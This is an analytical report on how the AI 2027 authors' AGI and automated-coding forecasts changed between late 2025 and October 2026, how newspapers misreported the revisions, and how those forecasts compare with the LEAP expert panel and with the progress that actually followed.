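titotal's critique weakened the model more than it weakened the case for 2027. Kokotajlo had held a 2027 median since late 2022, long before the model existed, and Lifland told AXRP that the timelines forecast was mainly an explanation of the authors' reasoning, not a calculation they had copied into the story. The modelling had pushed Kokotajlo's date later, since he gave the benchmark-gap argument as his main reason for moving to 2028. Readers who believed in 2027 because a rigorous model had produced it should have become much less confident after reading the critique, while those who trusted Kokotajlo's judgement had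 less reason to change their minds.

News stories seem not to have reported any of this. Roose and Douthat had published before titotal's post came out. When the Guardian returned to the scenario in January 2026, it used Marcus's phrase "work of fiction", which is easier to fit in a headline than a doubling time that shrinks by 15%. Newspaper readers could therefore learn that a well-known sceptic thought the scenario was nonsense, but they were unlikely to learn that the AI 2027 team had found errors in its model or that Lifland had already moved his date by two years.

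## The reported delay of AI 2027, November 2025 to January 2026

In November 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote on X that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in *AI 2027*. He added that the authors' timelines had been longer than 2027 when they published the scenario and were now a bit longer still. He said he usually gave the date as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

He gave this as a rough median, with a warning, and it was hardly a change. According to the record of past forecasts that the AI Futures Project published two months later, his median for AGI had already reached the end of 2029 in August.

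The Marketing AI Institute, which writes for business readers, correctly reported the new date as "around 2030". It mentioned the uncertainty and included Eli Lifland's clarification that 2027 was still possible but that the median was now roughly three years later. It also called 2030 the "new consensus" on when AGI "will" arrive, although a median date means only an even chance of arrival by then.

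Gary Marcus treated the post as a surrender. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he wrote that the United States had built its national policy around an idea "never grounded in a sound analysis of AI". He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was angry at having bought "a bill of goods".

"Postponed" is a reasonable word for what Kokotajlo believed, since in December he still expected "basically the same sequence of events" as in the scenario, maybe a year or two later. "Officially" is odder, because the authors had never promised that events would follow the scenario's schedule. Marcus also repeated his original objection that the future was far more likely to depart from the story than to follow it, but that is true of any detailed scenario.

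Marcus was right that Kokotajlo now thought AGI would probably not arrive this decade, though with a median around 2030, Kokotajlo considered this only slightly more likely than not. Marcus's conclusion that AGI "is NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term" doesn't follow from the revision. That term ends in January 2029, and in December Kokotajlo gave a 9% chance that AGI would arrive by the end of 2026.

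### What the December model calculated

At the end of December the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, with a website where visitors could change the inputs. The project warned that nobody should trust the model completely, because only some of the inputs came from data and the rest were intuitive guesses.

Like one of the methods behind *AI 2027*, the model extends the trend in METR's time horizons, in this case until they are long enough for an Automated Coder. The required length is one of the guesses. In the model, progress slows if companies run short of chips, money or energy, and speeds up as AI helps with the research. The model can also keep the old assumption that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last.

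After that, progress depends more on "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. An AI system that matches the best human researchers at this is a Superhuman AI Researcher. The last part of the model calculates how quickly such systems improve themselves until they reach superintelligence.

The time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence could be short or very long. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 26% chance that it would be less than a year and a 43% chance that it would be less than three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% by judgement, partly because the model left out AI's effect on making hardware and on the wider economy. Kokotajlo had little trust in the model's date for automated coding, and even less in its estimate of the time from there to superintelligence. Most of the newspapers nevertheless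 gave readers a forecast year for superintelligence, which depends on both.

For full automation of coding, the new model gave dates three to five years later than the one published with *AI 2027*. The larger figure comes from comparing single runs of the two models with all of Lifland's inputs at their medians. The old model produced a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke the difference down as follows:

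| Change to the model | Approximate effect |
|---|---|
| New estimates of inputs, mostly for how time horizons grow | 1 year later |
| Less help from AI with research before it can do all the coding | 2 years later |
| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | 1 year later |
| Computing power for experiments counted as a limit on progress | 1 year later |

The two-year item mostly corrected flaws in the old model, which had assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, even though discoveries tend to get harder to find. The old model also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI systems would help before they could do all the coding.

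Only about 0.6 years of the five-year revision came directly from AI systems' time horizons growing more slowly than the old model had predicted. The AI Futures Project wrote that its improvements to the model had changed its views more than new evidence had. The revision was therefore weak evidence that AI had slowed down, though Kokotajlo's phrase "somewhat slower" had encouraged people to read it as a sign of a slowdown.

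His own part of the announcement pushed the date back less than the news stories suggested. With his inputs, the model gave a date of about 2029 for an Automated Coder. If time horizons grew only at a steady exponential rate, the date would be 2034, or 2030 with the faster doubling time of recent models. He also tried a much cruder method, extrapolating AI companies' revenue. It was about $20 billion a year and growing roughly fourfold annually, and at that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031.

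Kokotajlo felt that an Automated Coder couldn't be more than five years away, but he suspected his intuition was wrong and mostly deferred to the model. He kept the model's median and widened the range on both sides. He gave a 9% chance of AGI by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that it still wouldn't exist in 2050.

He also said he had private information pointing towards somewhat shorter timelines, and that he expected to move his forecast earlier when he revisited it in one to three months. A reporter could accurately have written that he had moved his date later and thought he might soon move it earlier, though the story would have been a strange one.

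### The January stories

On 6 January 2026, The Guardian reported that a leading AI expert, Kokotajlo, had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". According to the version carried by the Irish Examiner, he and his co-authors now thought AI would probably be able to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and their new forecast set 2034 as the "horizon" for superintelligence.

The Guardian quoted Kokotajlo's November post but stopped before the words "around 2030". The story gave readers 2027, the early 2030s and 2034, but not the date he was giving people for AGI. To explain why forecast dates were moving later, it quoted Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert, who said people were realising "how jagged AI performance is". That may well have been true of other forecasters, but it wasn't the main reason for the new model's later dates, and the story didn't mention the repairs.

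The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* included "around 2030" and the uncertainty from Kokotajlo's November post. But it presented the post as his explanation of the update, which was not published until December. The story then reported "about a three-year delay to the process", with superintelligence in 2034, although it had already said that the original scenario put superintelligence in late 2027, seven years earlier. The group had first given three years as the change in the coding date, and later amended that figure to three to five.

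The "last technology" remark in the headline came from Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who told the newspaper that he didn't agree with the scenario's timeline. He was talking about what could happen if nobody works out how to make AI safe, and he called the timing an open question.

The business magazine Inc published the least accurate account. Sheridan (2026), in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*, opened by saying that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. This gave the wrong year for the catastrophe (2030 in the scenario), left out the ending in which people survive, and presented a story as a prediction. Sheridan then wrote that Kokotajlo forecast superintelligence for 2034 but didn't know "if and when" AI would destroy humanity, which wrongly implied that he had known before.

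Several of these headlines were about human extinction, although the revision was about the dates of technical milestones. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's later correction, a reader asked how the group's estimate of the chance of catastrophe had changed. One author replied that he didn't track it closely, and that bad news about governance and good news about technical safety had roughly cancelled out for him over the past few years. A later date gives people more time to prepare, but nobody in the group had said that humanity was safer.

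### The authors' correction

On 27 January the AI Futures Project published a correction with three complaints about the coverage. The project named the stories in The Guardian, The Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror, and also criticised The Washington Post.

The first was that The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. This is plainly true of Inc. The Mirror's headline was "AI expert reveals exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity", although the new forecast gave no date for the end of humanity.

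The complaint is harsher on The Guardian than its story deserves. The newspaper reported that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines. It also included Kokotajlo's statement that their timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication. But "most likely" is ambiguous: Kokotajlo meant that no other single year was likelier, while a reader could easily take it to mean that AGI would probably arrive in 2027. Including his 2028 median would have made the meaning clear.

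The second complaint was that The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post and the Mirror had compared the authors' old modal year, 2027, with the new model's output when every input is set to its median. That output isn't any person's forecast. The AI Futures Project added that The Washington Post had also compared the old mode with the new medians that Kokotajlo gave in a tweet. That is a smaller mistake, because both figures were his.

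To measure how far the authors changed their minds, a reader needs the same person, milestone and statistic on both dates. The last row of this table shows what she was more likely to see:

| What is compared | April 2025 | December 2025 or January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |
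| Lifland's median for automated coding | 2030 | Mid-2032 | About 2 years |
| Model's date for a superhuman coder, Lifland's median inputs | January 2027 | December 2031 | About 5 years |
| Superintelligence as reported | 2027, the scenario's date | 2034, one run of the new model | 7 years |

(A bare year counts as the middle of that year, which is the group's own convention. The coding row is slightly uneven, because in between the group replaced the superhuman coder with the Automated Coder, a somewhat easier milestone.)

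Kokotajlo's AGI forecast actually moved by about a third of the seven years that readers saw. The Guardian's dates for autonomous coding were more accurate, since a move from 2027 to the early 2030s is close to what the two models produced when run in the same way. But the Guardian wrongly presented that move as a change in what Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected. Lifland had never accepted the old model's early date, so his forecast had much less to change.

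The third complaint concerned the website, which in early January showed dates based on Lifland's inputs. According to the correction, The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post and the Mirror mistook these dates for Kokotajlo's view. The correction could also have listed Inc, where Sheridan stated that Kokotajlo forecast superintelligence for 2034.

The 2034 date wasn't Lifland's forecast either. His median for AGI was January 2035, and with his inputs the model's date for AGI was about a year and a half later. Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI, so 2034 makes no sense as his forecast for superintelligence. The date makes sense only as the result of a single run with median inputs, which can come out years earlier than the median of many runs. Nobody at the AI Futures Project had said that superintelligence had an even chance of arriving by 2034, but almost any reader would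 have understood the number that way.

Reporters could have seen whose inputs the site was using, because it said so in the top left corner. But Kokotajlo was the best-known author, and showing a colleague's numbers by default was a poor choice. The group changed the default to his inputs after the stories came out. It also conceded that the second mistake was easy to make, because it hadn't shown its old medians or its new modal year very prominently.

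The old medians were public, since Astral Codex Ten and Douthat had both published Kokotajlo's 2028 date. But a reporter on a deadline had to find the old median in an old podcast or blog post and the new one in a line of small print, and the only number in large type was the wrong one to compare.

The correction seems to have had little effect on the newspapers. Members of the group said in the AI Futures Project's comments that they had written to every publication's contact address. One replied, and it denied any error in its article. A reader who had handled a similar case advised them to write to the reporters and their editors by name.

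### From 2070 to 2027 and part of the way back

The correction also set out how both men's median dates for AGI had changed since 2018:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | | 2035 |
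| December 2024 | | 2032 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | |
| February 2025 | 2028 | |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | | 2033 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The early entries are rough. In 2018 Kokotajlo had only put a 30% chance on human-level machine intelligence by 2040, and Lifland later guessed that this "maybe" meant a median of about 2070. The forecasts are also for different events. The November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return", and one from 2023 was for the time when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Both men were reconstructing their own past views, which people usually make somewhat neater in hindsight, but most of Kokotajlo's entries quote something he wrote at the time.

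Even with a generous allowance for error, the forecasts moved mainly towards earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median fell by about 43 years between 2018 and the end of 2022, stayed at 2027 for two years, and then rose by about three and a half years. Lifland's fell from 2060 to 2031 before it began to rise. A reader who learned only of the delay would have missed a much larger change in the opposite direction, and might have thought that the forecasters kept pushing their dates back.

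Still, it was accurate to report in January 2026 that Kokotajlo had become noticeably less bullish. His median for AGI was about two and a half years away in January 2025 and almost five years away a year later. A year without AGI would explain only a small part of that shift.

In 2022, Lifland moved his forecast from 2060 to 2050 after he "badly underestimated" progress on two AI tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge. He later moved it earlier again when AI systems did better than he had guessed on a test of research engineering. He couldn't remember exactly why he had gone from 2038 to 2035, but thought it was at least partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. That possible influence is a reason not to treat the two authors' forecasts as independent. Their forecasts were 11 years apart when work on the first draft of *AI 2027* began and three years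 apart by publication.

The stories in The Guardian, The Independent and Inc left out all of this history. It wasn't collected in one place until three weeks after The Guardian's story, so a reporter in early January would have had to assemble it from old posts. But The Guardian and The Independent both quoted Kokotajlo saying that his timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication, and neither said how much longer.

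### How 2034 became Kokotajlo's date for AGI

Trade sites began repeating the number within a day. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) followed The Guardian's story closely, including its choice of outside experts, and gave 2034 for superintelligence. The line under its headline said that the "doomer scenario" had moved to 2030. AI already killed everyone in 2030 in the original scenario, so this can't have been a delay to the extinction. The story itself gave the date of the killing as "the mid-2030s" instead of mid-2030, an error of about five years.

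eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026), published the same day, accused the authors of "backpedaling". It had Kokotajlo saying that 2027 was "only a central estimate" at the time of publication. He had said that their timelines were longer than 2027, which is nearly the opposite, because most people would take a central estimate to be a median. eWeek did stress that the scenario was one possible future among many, and it described the ending in which humanity survives. It also recalled Kokotajlo's successful 2021 blog post, which is the closest any of these stories came to his forecasting record.

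Two days later Liu (2026), in *Former OpenAI researcher revises AGI timeline, pushing superintelligence hopes into the 2030s*, reported that Kokotajlo had moved his AGI forecast from 2027 to the early 2030s. The Guardian had given the early 2030s for autonomous coding, a different milestone. Liu's date happened to be much closer to Kokotajlo's actual AGI median, December 2030, than the 2034 in the other stories.

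The 2034 date was still in use on 12 October 2026, when *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), an article in Auton AI News, reported that Kokotajlo had revised his "median AGI estimate" from 2027 to 2034 in January. His median had actually been 2028 when AI 2027 was published, and in January it was December 2030. The word "median" made the claim seem verified. The article later gave 2034 as the date for superintelligence, conflating it with AGI.

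The meaning of the date changed in almost every retelling. It was originally the result of one run of a model with Lifland's inputs. The Guardian reported it as the group's new forecast for superintelligence, Inc as Kokotajlo's personal forecast, and Auton AI News as his median for AGI.

Voss also gave a new explanation, listing energy supply and data centre construction among the "concrete constraints" behind the revision. The December announcement partly supports this, since slower growth in computing power and staff accounted for about one of the five years. Voss didn't mention the corrected treatment of AI's help with research, which accounted for about two. The article then used Kokotajlo's supposed change of mind to introduce a series of sceptics, including Marcus, as though he had been moving towards their views.

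By then the January forecast was also out of date. The AI Futures Project had published new dates on 2 April, under the line "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" A note at the top of its correction directed readers to the new dates.

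## Shorter forecasts and a wider spread, February to October 2026

The later dates that newspapers reported in January 2026 stood for about three months. In April the AI Futures Project moved its dates for automated coding a year and a half earlier, and in August it moved them slightly earlier again. In spring 2026 a large panel of experts gave a median date for AGI of 2050. Readers who saw only one of these forecasts would have formed very different ideas of what informed people expected, depending on which one they saw.

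### Grading the scenario in February

In February Lifland and Kokotajlo compared *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They estimated the pace of progress on each measurable prediction, which on average was about 65% of the scenario's pace.

The individual results varied a lot. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. AI models did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, where the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5% rather than the predicted 85%. The 65% figure comes from averaging categories of predictions. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this a worse indicator. In July they added a note that newer data pointed to about 75% anyway.

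In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that speed, the 21 and 33 months become about 32 and 51, so the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo adjusted these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

Even the adjusted date for automated coding was earlier than Kokotajlo's median at the time, which was 2029. So five weeks after The Guardian reported that he had pushed his timeline back, his group published evidence that he might have pushed it back too far.

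### Why the dates moved in April

On 2 April Kokotajlo and colleagues announced that his median forecast for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both men's median forecasts for AGI, defined as Top-Expert-Dominating AI, also moved about a year and a half earlier. Most of the reasons they gave concerned the time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

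In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) says that the length of software task the best models complete half the time doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and about every four months after that. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a person.

Kokotajlo changed his assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland changed his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years of human work, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he reduced this to one year.

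By a rough calculation, these changes make the forecast date about two years earlier. The best 80% time horizon in April 2026 was about an hour and a half, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Reaching three working years, or about 6,000 hours, would take 12 doublings, or until autumn 2031 at 5.5 months each. Reaching one working year would take between ten and 11 doublings, or until autumn 2029 at four months each. Most of the difference comes from the faster doubling time, for which Kokotajlo had data, and the rest from his opinion of one model. The group's own forecasting model produces earlier dates than these because it allows later doublings to be easier and AI to speed up the research.

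Kokotajlo and colleagues also cited the popularity of coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. They gave a little weight to the views of researchers at AI companies who expected automated research even sooner. They reasoned that if nobody at the companies had expected automated coding by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it would happen by then.

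The METR trend is weaker evidence about AGI than about coding. Wiblin points out that the tasks are well specified and that software engineering is only part of AI research. The people METR hires also have to learn an unfamiliar codebase, and an employee who knew it well might need only a tenth of the time in some cases. By METR's rule of thumb, a model with a 50% success rate never completes about a third of the tasks at that level, however many times it tries. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that the measure is flawed but consider it the best single piece of evidence on when AI will automate coding.

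Some forecasters moved less on the same evidence. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed to the timelines research for *AI 2027*, originally forecast a superhuman coder in 2032, later than the authors did. During 2025 the authors' dates moved later, towards FutureSearch's, and in early 2026 they "snapped back". FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moved its date by only one year, to 2031. It argued largely that events had come to resemble the scenario, for example in the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies. That resemblance is a reason to take the scenario's politics more seriously, but it is weak evidence about how soon AI will write all the code.

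### Who reported the April update?

Web and news searches for coverage of the April update found stories on two small AI sites and none in a large newspaper. News indexes mostly cover recent weeks, so a national paper could have run a story in April that no longer appears. But several large newspapers had reported January's delay, and copies of those stories were easy to find.

The small sites did better than most of the large ones had in January. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) gave both men's old and new medians and explained that the milestone was automated software engineering. gentic.news' *AI-2027 Authors Accelerate AGI Timelines, Citing Rapid Progress in Agentic Coding* put AGI in the headline, although its figures were for coding. It also mistook "Daniel's Automated Coder (AC) median" for the name of the milestone. Still,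 both sites compared old and new medians from the same person for the same event.

The AI Futures Project made this easy by putting the old and new medians in the same sentence of its update. In January, reporters had to look for the old ones. The difference in attention is harder to explain, but it may be because the January story reversed a famous prediction, while the April one went part of the way back to it.

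The older story also continued into October 2026, when Voss reported that Kokotajlo had delayed AGI to 2034. The summary at the top of the article supported this with a March 2025 survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to achieve AGI. It also cited a 2024 remark by François Chollet, who created a well-known test of AI reasoning, that the industry's focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years. None of these opinions reflected anything that had happened since January.

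### Three methods in August

In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that their timelines had become "slightly shorter". Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from mid-2028 to November 2027, and Lifland's from mid-2030 to January 2030. Brendan Halstead gave a forecast of his own for the first time:

| Forecaster | 10% chance of an Automated Coder by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
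|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The early dates in the three forecasts fall within a five-month span, but the late dates are 40 years apart. A story that gave only the medians would have made the forecasts look much more alike than they are. Kokotajlo's median had also returned to 2027, eight months after the scenario's date for its superhuman coder, which is a slightly harder milestone.

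The group had become less happy with time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need. It added two other methods, one of which extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the group preferred, uses "coding uplift", or how many times faster those companies' programmers work with AI.

The simple version of the uplift method assumes that the gain over unaided work grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working at twice their unaided speed, a gain of one, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20 times, a gain of 19. Going from one to 19 takes a little over four doublings, which at his estimate of five months each gives May 2028. The full model, in which the doublings get shorter near the end, gives a somewhat earlier date.

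But estimates of the current uplift differ widely. A METR study found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of four times. With the other inputs unchanged, the Automated Coder would be forecast for about May 2029 if the current uplift were 1.2, and for about September 2027 if it were four.

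Kokotajlo became more confident because all three methods gave him "basically the same answer, independently", but he chose the inputs for each, so they are less independent than that suggests. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says in a footnote that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs. Lifland set his date later than the model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He had done the same with the 2025 model, giving 2030 for a superhuman coder when the model gave December 2028, and he now thought his own date had been the better one.

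The August update also changed, or at least clarified, what the group was forecasting. The group now assumed that development would go "as fast as is technically feasible", without a government slowdown, for example. Its earlier supporting documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some authors had assumed there would be none. This makes comparisons between the August dates and earlier ones slightly uncertain, even for the same person and milestone.

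### AI 2040 is a proposal

The assumption that nobody slows down is important because in July the same group had published a plan for slowing down, *AI 2040: Plan A*. The group wants governments and companies to delay superintelligence until 2040. A reader who knew only the titles *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* might wrongly conclude that the group had moved its forecast by 13 years.

The headline of Axios' *First look* called the essay a warning that "calls for slowing" the race, and the story described a proposal for "delaying the development of superintelligence to 2040". The essay proposed an international agreement, with a verified slowdown by the United States and China, and said AI companies should be open about nearly everything except their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, said that development should take many years, "maybe a decade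 or so", instead of a single year.

Axios did not report when the authors expected superintelligence if nobody adopted their plan, so readers could not tell how long the plan was meant to delay it. It would be much easier to imagine governments agreeing to a delay if superintelligence were expected in the early 2030s than if it were expected in the late 2020s, which would leave little time to negotiate.

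### The expert panel's 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to track the same people's opinions over several years. Its members include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the AI industry. The first results, published in November 2025, drew on almost 350 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

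The Forecasting Research Institute ran the eighth wave from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute repeated a question from the first wave about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an eight and agriculture a nine. Among people who answered both times, experts' ratings rose by an average of 0.2 points and superforecasters' by 0.39. Most people changed their answers by no more than a point.

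The same wave included questions about AGI, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. They then gave the year in which they expected this, assuming it happened at all.

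The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

So 2050 is the date with even odds only if AGI arrives this century. To get the overall chance, each conditional probability has to be multiplied by 80%:

| Year | Chance by then, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
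|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance passes 50% about halfway between 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057.

This is approximate, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers and may come from different people. Suppose three experts give chances of 100%, 80% and 30% that AGI arrives before 2100, and chances of 30%, 50% and 90% that it arrives by 2050 if it arrives at all. Multiplying the two medians gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 30%, 40% and 27%, and the median of those is 30%. Calculating the exact figure would require the individual answers.

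In its own heading, the panel wrote that a majority of the experts thought AGI would arrive this century, and gave "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". It stated the condition in the paragraph below, but a reporter who copied the heading would have made the mistake and put the experts' median about seven years too early. In a footnote to the post, the panel also described AGI differently, as AI that exceeds "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

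### A share of votes reported as a probability

An earlier LEAP question, from the first wave, had caused a longer argument. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's first report, originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble this scenario.

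The survey question was instead what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. An expert who was sure that progress would not be rapid, but expected a fifth of the panelists to call it rapid anyway, should have answered 20%. Another who gave rapid progress a 20% chance, and expected every panelist to recognise it if it happened, could have given the same answer.

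The pseudonymous blogger titotal, who had found errors in the *AI 2027* model, explained the problem in detail in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. titotal pointed out that many respondents had probably misread the question too, since it ran to three and a half pages and did not restate what it was asking at the end. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. A commenter objected that even the "slow" scenario included household robots that could load a dishwasher, which Metaculus users did not expect until 2032.

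The institute corrected the wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, who leads the project, defended the design, saying that forecasts of a future vote can be scored, while people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". He also argued that the report's main findings did not depend on this question. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows how likely the experts thought rapid progress was, and titotal suggested also asking them that directly.

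The Economist had covered the results before the correction. Its story, which NetEase reposted as *A new project aims to predict how quickly AI will progress*, reported that the average expert saw "only a one in five chance" of Dario Amodei's "powerful AI" by 2030. This repeated the report's mistake and added another, because the question was about the panel's scenario and did not mention Amodei's definition. In December, the technology blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who had learned of LEAP from The Economist, included both versions in one post, writing first that experts expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario and later that they gave it "only a 23% chance".

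The Economist did warn readers about the panel's accuracy. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best AI score was 19% when the survey began. The median expert expected 31% by the end of 2025, and Google reached 29% by August.

### Why are the forecasts decades apart?

Part of the gap between Kokotajlo's November 2027 and the panel's 2050 exists because the dates are for different milestones. Kokotajlo's is for an Automated Coder, which could replace a company's programmers and still be worse than people at most other jobs. The AI Futures Project's Top-Expert-Dominating AI is a better match for the panel's AGI. Moving the January medians for that milestone a year and a half earlier, as the group did in April, gives about mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland. Even Lifland's date is more than 16 years before the panel's.

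Most of the gap probably comes from different beliefs about how fast AI will improve, because the remaining difference in definitions is too small to explain it. LEAP's AGI must be on sale at a reasonable price, and half the panel must agree that it exists, which could add a few years. But it only has to beat a strong professional, while the AI Futures Project's must match the top experts.

The panel's forecasts for METR's benchmark support this. The median expert expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030. Getting there from an hour and a half takes fewer than two and a half doublings. At four months per doubling, AI would reach eight hours in about February 2027, so these experts expected the trend to slow sharply, and very soon. Their median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and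 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast different dates even though they use the same definition and model. In a comment on its blog, the AI Futures Project guessed that the biggest difference outside the model was "pure vibes-level". When Kokotajlo extrapolates the progress of coding agents, 2027 or 2028 feels right to him, but it feels too soon to Lifland.

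Wiblin tried to identify what people with short and long timelines disagree about. Neither group knows how many skills AI needs before it can improve itself without human help, or whether current models lack some essential ability, such as learning from a few examples. It is also unclear whether training on tasks that a computer can check, such as programming, makes AI better at untidy work like running a café. And if AI takes over AI research, progress might only double in speed because of a shortage of computing power for experiments. People who answer these questions differently can look at the same graph and expect superintelligence in 2028 or in 25 years.

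Wiblin himself expected AGI about a year sooner after seeing the evidence of early 2026, and he thought this was a typical change among the people he read. He had spent the previous winter preparing a video on why forecasts were getting longer. By the time he published it, they were getting shorter again, and he called the video possibly "the worst-timed thing I've ever published".

### Were the short dates hype?

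On 24 October Todd published his scoring of forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that almost everyone had underestimated the pace, the public and the superforecasters most of all, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. His rule of thumb was that anything a leader promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

Todd had made formal forecasts as a member of LEAP, and he scored himself too. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most panelists did. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

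The largest errors were in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize Problem until about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted the breakthroughs in mathematics, and Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

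The Forecasting Research Institute had noticed the same pattern in its panel. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI had already outpaced most of the forecasters' near-term expectations on benchmarks by the end of 2025. By contrast, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in a different survey were mostly accurate on five tests related to AI research. The typical respondent to that survey was a junior AI professional who expected human-level AI by 2040.

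The company leaders' record also depends on how strictly one scores their forecasts. By the AI Forecast Ledger's count, only one of five prominent AI forecasts that had come due by September 2026 was right. The misses include Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code that year. A forecast that comes true a year late is a miss in the ledger, whereas Todd would consider it fairly close. Five forecasts, chosen for their prominence, are too few to establish how accurate the leaders are.

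Todd's results are less decisive than they look from the number of examples, because many of the errors have the same cause. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. It did, so everyone who had expected a return to the old pace was wrong about many benchmarks at once. Forecasters did better on the economy, where most correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now.

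None of this tests a date for AGI, but on the claims that Todd could check, company leaders were too early by months, while many of the people who were supposed to correct for the hype were too late by years. That weakens the usual charge that the leaders exaggerated what AI would soon do in order to raise money, although they may still have had that motive.

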